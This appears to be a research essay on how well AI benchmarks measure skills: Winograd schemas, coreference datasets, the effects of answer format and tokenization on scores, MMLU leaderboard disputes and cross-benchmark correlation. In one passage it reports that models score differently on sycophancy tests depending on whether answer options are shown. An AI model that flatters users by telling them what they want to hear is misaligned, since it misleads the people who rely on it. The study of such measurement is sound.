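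In a February 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned that he expected the challenge to produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any progress on understanding. He also thought it was a mistake to focus on one type of sentence among thousands. Two months later, the computational linguist Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to score far above chance, and he was later the first author of "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge".

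In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that the challenge require systems to explain their answers. Its creators decided against this because they had no clear way to grade explanations. The requirement would have made the test harder, since models that choose the right noun often cannot pick out the right explanation. But Kocijan and colleagues suspect that they would then have written about the difficulty of grading.

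The collection also covers a small part of commonsense. Only one schema involves what people believe about other people's beliefs, and almost none draw on practical crafts such as knitting. This is because so few ideas met the six conditions that Davis could not pick a subject and then write schemas for it.

Kocijan and colleagues made two separate claims in 2022. The first is that a high score on the challenge does not establish commonsense reasoning, and the reasons for this do not depend on any particular model. The second is that the systems of the time lacked common sense, for which they cite nonsensical answers from language models and errors in speech transcription. That evidence concerns systems from 2022 and earlier, and later models are much stronger. A newer model might have plenty of common sense, but its score on the challenge would still be poor evidence of it.

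### Does a good score carry over to ordinary pronouns?

Even if doing well on the challenge does not establish commonsense, the challenge might still be a good, demanding test of coreference. Many coreference researchers have used it as a challenge set, a test built from cases thought to be harder than ordinary examples of the same task. In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada and Cheung (2024) state and test the assumption behind this practice. Let *C* be the challenge set, *D* another dataset for the same task, and *U*(θ, *C*) the score of system θ on *C*. The *challenge set assumption* is that for any two systems θ and φ, if *U*(θ, *C*) > *U*(φ, *C*), then *U*(θ, *D*) > *U*(φ, *D*). In other words, the system that does better on the hard cases also does better on the ordinary ones.

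One study used 11 English datasets. Six contain pronouns from existing texts, such as news, exams, Wikipedia and conversations. The other five are Winograd-style sets, including the original challenge, WinoGrande and Definite Pronoun Resolution. Every item had the same form, with a short passage, a marked pronoun and two candidate antecedents, only one of them correct. For pronouns from existing texts, the passage was the sentence with the pronoun and the two before it, and the wrong candidate was something else mentioned in the passage.

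Porada and Cheung mainly compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model given 32 worked examples in its prompt, with Maverick, a specialized coreference system trained on OntoNotes. They also combined the two, using Maverick's answer when it linked the pronoun to more than one other expression in the passage, and Llama's answer otherwise.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick | Combined |
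|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | Written for the test | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| OntoGUM | Existing texts in many genres | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PreCo | English exams | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Llama wins on the original challenge by 11 points but loses on both sets of ordinary text by 6. This reversal is enough to refute the assumption as a general rule, and the same pattern held across nearly all 11 datasets. The assumption did hold for language models compared with an older rule-based system, since the models generally won on both kinds of text. It is a reasonable guess when one system is better overall, but unreliable when two systems have different strengths.

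Maverick's training probably explains some of its advantage. OntoGUM follows the same annotation guidelines as OntoNotes, so Maverick had already learned its conventions. But Maverick also did better on ARRAU, whose guidelines differ from those of OntoNotes.

KnowRef was the only Winograd-style set on which Llama did not beat Maverick. It consists of altered text from internet forums, so it falls between datasets of naturally occurring text and datasets of invented sentences. The result therefore fits the wider pattern, in which Llama's advantage depends on sentences written for a test.

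Porada and Cheung first checked whether Llama was neglecting grammatical clues. Gender and number often settle pronouns in ordinary text, but Winograd schemas are built so that these never help. Telling the model the grammatical gender of each candidate raised its accuracy on ARRAU from 0.86 to only 0.87, and other clues did not help. Telling it the correct answer raised accuracy to 0.99, so it could use information given this way.

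They then suggest a different, untested explanation. In a Winograd schema, the right answer is always the noun that could most sensibly replace the pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "the trophy is too large" makes sense and "the suitcase is too large" doesn't. Language models learn by predicting likely text, so the test resembles their training. Ordinary pronouns don't always work this way. In "The mayor talked to the reporter for an hour. Then he drove home", either noun could replace "he", and most readers choose the mayor because the passage is about the mayor.

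Llama's training data may also have included some of the test. By one estimate, up to 30% of the original challenge's items appear in the text used to train such models. This could have inflated Llama's score of 0.82, but WinoGrande has almost no such overlap, and Llama beat Maverick there too.

Porada and Cheung found that methods that had succeeded on the Winograd challenge by 2024 did not succeed on every kind of pronoun. They do not claim that language models cannot resolve ordinary pronouns, and they say that a better prompt might exist and that larger models would probably do better.

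### Newer results

Winograd-style items leave little room for improvement. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, and people score 94%. Errors in the items also limit how high scores can meaningfully go. Researchers preparing *WinoWhat*, a reworded copy of the WinoGrande validation set, removed 82 of the set's 1,267 sentences for problems such as bad grammar or an answer that word association gives away.

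Rewording lowered every model's score. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT 66B from 69% to 58%. The models may have depended on the original phrasing, but some of the drop may come from a change in scoring. The reworded versions move the blank to the end, so the researchers compared how probable the options themselves were, instead of how probable the rest of the sentence was after each option. Memorization had little effect on the WinoGrande scores, although one large training corpus contains 58.2% of the original challenge.

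For ordinary text, the best recent evidence comes from an annual competition in multilingual coreference resolution. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík et al., 2025) reports on nine systems and 22 datasets in 17 languages. Each system has to find the referring expressions in a document, without a list of candidates, and group those that refer to the same thing, such as "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he". In Spanish, Czech and several other languages, it also has to recover pronouns that the writer left out. The organizers say that Winograd-style benchmarks give an "overly narrow view" of coreference.

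Scores in the table are F1 averages over three standard ways of comparing a system's groups with the annotators' groups.

| 2025 entry | All 22 datasets | English, mixed genres (GUM) | English novels (LitBank) | Ancient Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, specialized system | 75.8 | 76.1 | 81.8 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, further trained | 63.0 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, examples in the prompt | 61.7 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 80.2 |
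| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained | 59.8 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 0.0 |

CorPipe, the specialized system, won by nearly 13 points overall, but Llama won on English novels and Gemini beat CorPipe by 10 points on Ancient Hebrew. Llama failed completely there because its training had gone wrong.

Part of the gap comes from annotation conventions. Gemini usually agreed with the annotators on the referring expressions it marked, but it missed many of theirs. Someone who has not practiced on these datasets would not know exactly which phrases count. Novák and colleagues similarly note that CorPipe had been tuned to this collection for years and the language models for only a few months. They call it premature to dismiss the language models.

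The 2026 competition suggests they were right. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík et al., 2026) reports that traditional systems still led across 27 datasets in 19 languages. But *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026) puts the new CorPipe only 2.8 points ahead of the other entries in the track for language models, down from 12.9 points a year earlier. The datasets changed between the two years, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. CorPipe also contains a pretrained language model, so the comparison is between a model adapted to link expressions and models that write out an annotated text.

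Language models had come close to human accuracy on Winograd-style items by 2023, but specialized systems still had a small lead over them on full coreference in 2026. Someone who treated the Winograd challenge as a hard version of coreference would have expected language models to catch up on full coreference first.

### One benchmark, two tasks

The original challenge has one format, a choice between two nouns. It counts as two tasks only when tasks are sorted by skill, because its 273 sentences then appear under both commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution.

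Each item requires both skills. For the trophy sentence, a system has to know how objects fit into containers and work out that "it" refers to one of the two things just mentioned. A test by Elazar and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much difficulty the second step adds. It fills in the noun and hides the decisive word instead, so there is no reference to resolve. They trained RoBERTa on both versions of the same WinoGrande items, and it got both twins right 55.9% of the time in the usual version and 65.0% in the modified one. The items were easier without a referent to choose, but RoBERTa still missed at least one twin in 35% of pairs. The format also changed, so the nine-point difference is not a clean measure of the coreference part.

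A wrong answer may come from missing knowledge or a misread pronoun, and a right answer may also come from association or memory. This makes Llama's 11-point advantage over Maverick on the original challenge hard to interpret. Better coreference alone can't explain it, because Maverick did better on ordinary pronouns. Llama may know more about the world, but the test also suits the way language models learn, which would produce the same advantage.

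Every item in the Winograd Schema Challenge combines commonsense and coreference, so the score measures how well a system does when it needs both. To separate the two skills, a researcher would have to vary one while holding the other constant. Items about trophies and suitcases with no pronoun would test commonsense, and items with pronouns that need no special knowledge to resolve would test coreference. If a system passed the first set but failed the original schemas, the pronouns would be the likely cause.

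## Does a score survive a change of format?

Separating a skill from a format is easier in principle than separating the two skills in a Winograd item, because researchers can keep the same questions and change only the format. The score nearly always changes when they do, and arithmetic alone accounts for part of the change.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of questions. If it has to write its own answers, it scores 60%. If the same questions come with four options, it also guesses right on a quarter of the remaining 40%, so it scores 70%. On true/false questions it would score 80%. In general, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n* with *n* options.

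Guessing also narrows the gap between models' scores. Two models that know 60% and 80% of the answers are 20 points apart on open questions but only 15 apart with four options. Reversing the formula gives the share of answers a model knows, *k* = (*ns* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *s* is the multiple-choice score and *n* is the number of options.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the three wrong options on every question it doesn't know would get half of those questions right and score 80%. A model can also work out the right answer and then pick the wrong letter. In practice, changing the format often changes which of two models scores higher, and blind guessing alone could cause that only by luck.

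### The jump from 64% to 89% on SuperGLUE

*Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines a case in which the model and the format changed together. BERT scored 64% on SuperGLUE's Winograd items, no better than always giving the more common answer, while RoBERTa scored 89%. RoBERTa's developers had also changed the *formalization*, the full set of choices that turn a dataset into inputs, outputs, a training loss and a scoring rule.

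In SuperGLUE's pronoun task, each item marks a pronoun and a noun phrase, and the system decides whether the pronoun refers to the noun phrase. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", the item might mark "he" and "Jim". The BERT baseline answered this yes/no question directly. RoBERTa's developers instead hid the pronoun, collected the noun phrases that could fill the gap, and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. SuperGLUE doesn't supply the other candidates, so the developers extracted them with language-processing software.

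Liu and colleagues built a series of six formalizations that runs from one method to the other. In the table, each row after the first differs from the row above it by one change.

| Formalization | How it works | RoBERTa, validation | BERT, validation | RoBERTa, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Span | Judges the marked phrase, yes or no, from the model's internal representations of the phrase, the pronoun and the sentence | 65.4 | 66.3 | 80 |
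| P-Sent | Puts the phrase in place of the pronoun and judges the resulting sentence, yes or no | 63.5 | 67.3 | 67 |
| MC-Sent-NoPairLoss | Trains the same way, but at test time says yes only if the phrase beats the other candidates | 67.3 | 72.1 | 86 |
| MC-Sent-NoSoftmax | Also trains on all of a sentence's candidates together | 78.1 | 70.2 | 77 |
| MC-Sent | Makes the candidates compete during training, so that close calls count for more | 82.0 | 68.3 | 77 |
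| MC-MLM | Hides the pronoun and scores each candidate with the word-prediction layer the model already had | 86.5 | 76.9 | 86 |

The validation and test columns measure different things. Liu and colleagues trained each formalization 60 times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and random seed. The validation figures are the 75th percentile of those 60 runs on 104 items, so they describe a fairly good run. The test figures are the scores of one system that combines the five best runs, measured on 146 other items.

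Switching from BERT with P-Span to RoBERTa with MC-MLM, the same two pairings as on the leaderboard, adds 20.2 points on validation. How much of this comes from the better model depends on the order of the steps. Switching BERT to MC-MLM first adds 10.6 points, and then replacing BERT with RoBERTa adds 9.6 more. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa first lowers the score by 0.9, and then switching to MC-MLM adds 21.1. RoBERTa beats BERT only in the three formalizations that train on the candidates together, so P-Span, the SuperGLUE baseline's method, would have hidden the improvement in the model.

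The paper's summary says that multiple choice by itself adds 2 to 6 points, but this figure needs checking. The text attributes "the 6% gain" to the step from P-Sent to MC-Sent-NoPairLoss. That is the right comparison, because the two differ only in whether the model compares the candidates with each other at test time. But on that step the test score rises from 67 to 86, a gain of 19 points, while RoBERTa's validation score rises by only 3.8. The reported figures fit the step from P-Span to MC-Sent-NoPairLoss instead, where the test score rises from 80 to 86 and validation scores rise by 1.9 points for RoBERTa and 5.8 for BERT. This step also replaces the pronoun with the noun phrase in the input, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiple choice. And with 104 validation items, the two validation gains amount to about two items and six.

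The test set is not much larger. For a score of 86% on 146 items, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 146), or 2.9 points, and the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. A rise from 80 to 86 is a difference of nine items. Comparing the two systems item by item would be somewhat more sensitive, since they answered the same questions, but nine items would still be weak evidence. Running the training 60 times shows how much the result depends on the settings and the random seed, but not how much it depends on which 146 sentences were in the test. The 21-point gap between P-Span and MC-MLM on validation is much less likely to be due to chance than any of the small differences.

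The pattern did not hold on WinoGrande. With a medium-sized training set, RoBERTa scored 67.5% with MC-MLM and 65.9% with P-Span, while the other four formalizations scored between 50.4% and 53.9%, close to chance. Letting the model compare candidates added almost nothing, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help on other Winograd-like data.

They treat the gains from extracting candidates as irrelevant to the benchmark's purpose, and they ask benchmark makers either to provide the candidates or to forbid their use. Either rule would make scores comparable but leave open which version is the proper Winograd test. The original challenge always offered both nouns, so RoBERTa's method was in one respect closer to it than SuperGLUE's yes/no question.

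### The same questions with and without options

Evaluators today mostly prompt a finished model instead of training it for each benchmark, so they no longer choose a training loss. They still choose between giving options and asking for open answers. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, took 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 300 short deduction problems from an older set called bAbI. They posed each problem as a short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false question. Because the problems are the same, a difference in score comes from the format or from the options they wrote for it.

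The five-option questions always ended with "Something else". That option was never correct in one version, and in another it was correct on a fifth of the problems, like every other option. The table gives the GSM8K results alongside what the guessing formula predicts from the short-answer score.

| Model | Short answer | Predicted with five options | "Something else" never right | "Something else" right on a fifth |
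|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 89.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0 | 58.4 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

When "Something else" was never right, the formula's prediction was within three points of the actual score for four of the five models. The smallest model scored far below the 20% expected from random guessing. When "Something else" was sometimes right, every model but the smallest scored lower than before, and all five scored below their short-answer results.

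The formula did worse on the deduction problems. On short answers, GPT-3.5 scored 52.7% and Llama 3 8B scored 53.7%. With five answer options and "Something else" never the correct one, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.3% and Llama rose to 69.7%. Someone who saw only the multiple-choice scores would think Llama was far better at deduction.

Song and colleagues also checked by hand whether the reasoning before each final choice was correct. GPT-3.5's reasoning on GSM8K was right 80–81% of the time in all the five-option versions, about the same as its short-answer score. Its final choice was right 83.7% of the time at best and 16.7% at worst, when "Something else" was always the right option. It often solved the problem but failed to conclude that none of the listed numbers matched. Some models recalculated repeatedly to reach a listed number, and some never stated a choice. Each model had a single grader.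 The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. The hand check is still the most direct evidence that a model can solve a problem and then choose the wrong option.

On true/false questions about proposed answers to GSM8K problems, Gemma 7B accepted 98.3% of the right answers but rejected only 10.0% of the wrong ones. Because it said "true" to nearly everything, its average score would depend mostly on the proportion of true statements in the test.

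*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five leading models on near-identical items with and without answer options. Most of its benchmarks concern safety, but it includes MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, as a check on ability. On MMLU, the models scored 9.2 points higher with options. Blind guessing could explain a gap that large only if they failed about 37% of the open questions. Without options, they scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Across all the benchmarks, the models gave the desired answer to 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice items and 843 of 1,100 open ones.

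Guessing cannot explain a higher score without the options. More likely, the options show the model a flattering or prejudiced answer that it would not have written unprompted, though Gringras did not test this. The scoring also differed, because software extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while another language model judged the open ones. Gringras therefore reads the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures and does not claim that the models were safer in one format.

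Earlier work that Gringras cites found that removing the answer options lowered scores by about 25 points on average, much more than the 9.2-point drop on MMLU. The two results come from different models and questions, so they don't show that newer models depend less on options.

A format can also change without the tester noticing. Gringras tested map-reduce, a common arrangement in which software splits a question among several model calls and combines the results. The split usually removed the answer options, which appeared in 75 of 150 inputs before it but in at most five at any position after it. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average. On the sycophancy test, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Some of these changes may have occurred because the models were in effect answering open-ended questions on a test labeled multiple-choice.

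A comparison between formats shows little about the effect of format when each format has different questions. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested three models on questions about Scrum, a method of organizing software teams. The models did best on ordinary multiple choice and worse on true/false questions and on questions with several right options. Guessing would predict higher scores on true/false than on multiple choice. But because each format had its own 32 questions, the true/false statements may have been trickier or covered harder rules, and no analysis of the scores could separate that from an effect of format. With 32 questions and a score near 90%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The questions with several right options were also marked more strictly, because a model had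 to name the exact set. The study still serves its own purpose of showing where models fail on exam-like material.

### Letters, brackets and the order of the options

Reordering the options is a smaller format change than removing them, but it can also affect the score. Models tend to favor certain positions in a list, and one study that Gringras cites found that reordering the options moved accuracy by 13–75%, depending on the benchmark. A standard remedy is to ask each question several times with the options rotated.

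Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, applied that remedy and then varied the remaining parts of the format. They tested seven models on five benchmarks of questions about images, using 48 formats that mean the same thing to a person. The formats combined four kinds of label (A, a, 1 or I), four ways to punctuate the label, and three ways to separate the options. On one benchmark, A-OKVQA, the model LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest to first when the format changed, with almost 50 points between the two scores.

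Part of the cause is how models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the prompt never contains the separate token "A" that the model must produce. In formats split this way, LLaVA-1.5 scored 43 points lower on average and LLaVA-OV 31 points lower. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer keeps the letter separate in all 48 formats, varied least. Two other models did no worse without the separate letter, so this kind of split can lower scores but doesn't always.

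Larger models' scores are not reliably steadier across formats. On one of the benchmarks, the larger version of Qwen2.5-VL varied less across the 48 formats than the smaller one, but the larger version of Gemma 3 varied more, with 5.9 points between its best and worst formats against 3.9 for the smaller one. GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. A four-point swing is larger than many of the gaps between neighboring models on a leaderboard, though too small to affect a comparison between a weak model and a strong one.

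Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and compared the new ranking of models with the multiple-choice ranking, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.09 on A-OKVQA, 0.52 on a second benchmark and 0.67 on a third. Seven models make 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.52 means that about 16 pairs kept their order and 5 switched. Another language model marked the open answers, and the team did not check its marking systematically on every dataset, so some of the disagreement may be marking error.

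### One task name, several tests

These details matter for anyone reading published scores, because a benchmark's name does not specify them. Evaluation software uses the word "task" in a further sense that includes them. *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to a widely used program from the research lab EleutherAI, defines a task as a dataset, a prompt template and a scoring configuration. *Tasks*, which documents the Inspect program from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a task as a recipe made of a dataset, a solver (the procedure that gets an answer out of the model) and a scorer.

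Neither definition mentions a skill. Both are close to what Liu and colleagues call a formalization, and both make a task easy to change while its name stays the same. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* explains that a user of its program can add a suffix to a task's name to run one dataset as lettered multiple choice, as unlabeled answers that the model scores one by one, as written output that ends in a letter, or as step-by-step reasoning with no options. In Inspect, a user can replace the solver from the command line. Bowman and Dahl would count a change from lettered options to a free answer as a new task, but in the software it is a setting.

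A 2023 dispute over MMLU showed how a change of format can affect a leaderboard. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a public ranking of open models. Users noticed that LLaMA, then at the top, scored much lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced the model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences among three programs that were all supposed to run MMLU on the same questions.

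The prompts differed slightly. One left out the line naming the subject, for example, and another added the word "Question". The larger difference lay in how each program decided what the model had answered:

- The original program, by the benchmark's makers, compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest. A model got the point even if it would really have written some other word.
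- HELM, a suite from Stanford University, took the text the model would actually write, and it had to be the right letter.
- EleutherAI's program, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
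| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by about seven points under two of the programs and lost by four under the third. GPT-NeoX, the weakest model in the table, scored highest under that third program, where LLaMA 65B scored lowest. GPT-NeoX did about as well as guessing when it had to produce a letter, but it assigned somewhat higher probability to the text of right answers.

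EleutherAI's volunteers later changed their program to match the original, which closed that gap, but the general problem remains. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites an outside team that measured a Gemini model at 65.22% on MMLU where Google had reported 71.8%, both with five worked examples in the prompt. It says developers often publish too little about their prompts for others to repeat the test.

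Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined the MMLU records of Hugging Face's leaderboard with those of HELM. The two sources shared 22 models. The leaderboard data give the probability that a model assigned to the right option, while the HELM data record only whether its answer was right. The same models looked more able in the HELM data. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities to right or wrong by taking each model's most probable option, most of the average difference disappeared. Individual models still differed between the sources, by amounts and even in directions that varied with the subject. In this case, a large part of the disagreement came from how each source defined a score.

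### A standard that reports the better of two formats

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tries to end such confusion for multiple-choice benchmarks. Its first example is ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored almost the same on Hugging Face's leaderboard, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but Meta's documentation for Llama 3 lists 67.6% and 78.6%. Meta showed the models the answer options, and the leaderboard did not.

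In the *multiple-choice formulation*, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the model outputs a letter. In the *cloze formulation*, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluation program adds each option in turn as the answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that text. The options never appear together, so the model has no way to handle "none of the above".

Cloze scores also need a correction, because long answers and unusual words are improbable whether or not they are right. For example, "whirlpool bath" gets a lower score than "bathtub" because of its wording alone. One correction scores each answer by ln(*P*(*a* | *q*) / *P*(*a* | *u*)), where *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of the answer *a* given the question *q*, and *P*(*a* | *u*) is its probability given a prompt *u* with no question. Others divide the log-probability by the length of the answer.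 OLMES fixes one method for each benchmark, and each choice scores, on average, within about a point of the best method for each model.

OLMES also standardizes the prompt wording and five hand-picked worked examples, and it puts a space before each letter so that the letter is the same token in the option and the answer. Its most important rule is to run both formulations and report the better score.

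Gu and colleagues give a good reason for this, which is that models have to learn to answer lettered questions. One 7-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score had already risen well above chance. The multiple-choice score then overtook the cloze score. The eight weakest of the 15 models they tested were near chance on ARC-Challenge with lettered options but above it with cloze. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with options and 69.0% without them. Using only one format would therefore misjudge either the weakest or the strongest models.

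The rule can make two models' scores hard to compare. On ARC-Challenge, the standard lists Llama 2 7B at 54.2%, from the cloze formulation, and Llama 2 13B at 67.3%, from multiple choice. Some of the 13-point gap may reflect knowledge of science, and some may reflect that the larger model had learned to use the answer letters. Gu and colleagues mark which method each score comes from, so readers can see the switch, but an average over ten benchmarks hides it.

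Developers still use the standard, at least for models that have finished only the first stage of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later model family from the same institute, follows it for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. *OPEN-1B* (2026) follows it too, except that it saves computing time by testing MMLU and some other benchmarks only with lettered options. It makes an exception for an overall average, which takes the better score from the two formulations. In its table, the small comparison model, OLMo 2 1B, scores 26.9% on MMLU after training on 4 trillion tokens, where guessing would give 25%. A score like that mainly shows that the model has not learned the format, which is the case the two-formulation rule was written for.

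OLMES does not cover questions without options, step-by-step reasoning or chat models, all of which Gu and colleagues leave to later work. Its successors have had to go beyond it; *Olmo 3* (2025), for instance, reports separate averages for mathematics and coding, with benchmarks such as GSM8K that require the model to produce its own answer.

### Noise to remove, or a different thing measured

Some researchers see these effects as noise. They hold that MMLU measures knowledge and that the brackets, the letters and the method of extracting the answer interfere with the measurement, so the field should standardize on one good procedure. Liu and colleagues take this view of Winograd candidates, and Gu and colleagues mostly share it. The opposing view is that a score in a new format measures something else. Bowman and Dahl's definition of a task implies this, and Rosenthal and colleagues come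 close to it when they say that multiple choice on images is a separate evaluation setting that doesn't directly measure how well models answer without options.

A standard procedure makes scores comparable whichever view is right, but it doesn't make them valid. If everyone agreed to write options as "(A)", the scores would be reproducible, but some models would lose 30 or 40 points because of how their tokenizers split text.

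Researchers could test the two views with a design like Campbell and Fiske's, using several formats and at least two unrelated subjects and recording how much each model gains or loses from each format. If the effects are noise, a model's gain in one subject should not predict its gain in the other, and averaging over many wordings should shrink the differences between formats. If choosing among options is an ability of its own, a model that gains or loses from a format in one subject should do the same in the others, and averaging would not remove the pattern.

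The data from Song and colleagues allow a rough version of this test, with only two subjects and five models. When "Something else" was never the right answer, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B did better with options than without them on both arithmetic and deduction, while Llama 3.2 1B did much worse on both. GPT-4o did slightly worse on both, but the differences were too small to mean much. GPT-3.5 did better on one subject and worse on the other. These results tentatively suggest a stable difference between models. So does the finding that a model learns to answer lettered questions at a particular stage of training, after it already knows some of the answers.

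The evidence on punctuation points the other way. Rosenthal and colleagues chose the best of the 48 formats for each model on one benchmark and used it on the others. On A-OKVQA, scores rose by more than 20 points on average because some models had been failing with other formats. On the other benchmarks, the average change was one point or less in either direction. Apart from the outright failures, the punctuation that works best for a model seems to depend mostly on the benchmark used to choose it, so it is sensible to use a fixed standard or average over several formats.

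A repeatable effect is not always a skill, however. A model that loses 40 points whenever "(A" appears will do so in every subject, but that is not a weakness in reasoning or even in choosing. To decide whether an effect reflects a skill, researchers would also have to ask whether the difference matters outside the test. A company that wants a model to sort incoming letters into five departments needs it to choose well from a list, so a multiple-choice score is closer to the ability the company cares about. A doctor who types a question into a chat window supplies no options, so the model would not have the help that raised the MMLU scores of Gringras's models by 9.2 points.

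## Do benchmarks named for the same skill agree with one another?

Experiments that keep a benchmark's questions and change its format show how much its score can move, but not whether two benchmarks named for the same skill measure the same thing. Porada and Cheung compared two systems, and the one that did better on Winograd sentences did worse on ordinary pronouns, so tests that share at least one skill label, coreference, can disagree. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design offers a way to check any such label.

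### A grid of skills and formats

For example, the design might cover two skills, commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution, and two formats, multiple choice and free text. It then needs four tests, one for each combination of skill and format. A researcher gives all four to the same set of models and correlates the scores for each pair of tests. Here are some invented results.

| | Commonsense, multiple choice | Coreference, multiple choice | Commonsense, free text |
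|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, multiple choice | 0.80 | | |
| Commonsense, free text | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| Coreference, free text | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The scores follow format more than skill. Tests of the same skill in different formats correlate at 0.55, which is moderate and only just above the 0.50 between tests that share neither skill nor format. Campbell and Fiske wanted this correlation to be strong and to exceed the correlation between tests of different skills in the same format, which here is 0.80. Multiple-choice coreference scores are a better predictor of which models will do well on multiple-choice commonsense than scores on the other commonsense test.

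Even the 0.55 overstates how much the skill labels matter. Stronger models do better on nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate. Suppose each of the four tests correlates at 0.70 with general ability. Two tests with nothing else in common would then correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The partial correlation, which is what remains after taking out general ability, is (*r* − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49). It is 0.61 when *r* is 0.80, but 0.12 when *r* is 0.55 and 0.02 when *r* is 0.50.

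A high correlation between two reasoning benchmarks supports their shared label only if it is higher than their correlations with benchmarks for other skills.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

Existing benchmarks don't cover every combination of skill and format, because each team picks its own. Desai and colleagues' *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapts the design to 56 benchmarks that were already available, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety.

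They first decided which benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing. They took a short phrase from the paper that introduced each benchmark, such as "mathematical reasoning" for GSM8K or "commonsense inference" for HellaSwag, and grouped similar phrases under one "assigned concept". They used HELM's category for a benchmark if it already had one. The capability concepts were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The seven safety concepts included bias and refusal (declining harmful requests).

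These labels are coarse. "Reasoning" covers school arithmetic, logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and EntityMatching, in which a system decides whether two database records describe the same thing. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks could come from grouping such different tasks under one label.

The team ran 53 models on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark and then dropped eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored barely better than the median model. On the other four, scores mostly reflected whether a model followed the output format. One of these was bAbI, where the prompt asked for a single word but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north" for a route to the garden. Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

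For the remaining 48 benchmarks, the team correlated the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks. With the exception of summarization, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no better on average than those with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge". The difference was zero to two decimal places.

Safety benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe text often barely agreed with others under the same label, and some pairs correlated negatively. The average correlation between benchmarks sharing a label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately.

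Rankings discard a lot of information, so the team also examined individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. They fitted the formula twice for each pair of benchmarks, once giving each model a single ability across both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability on each. They compared how well the two versions predicted answers held back from the fitting.

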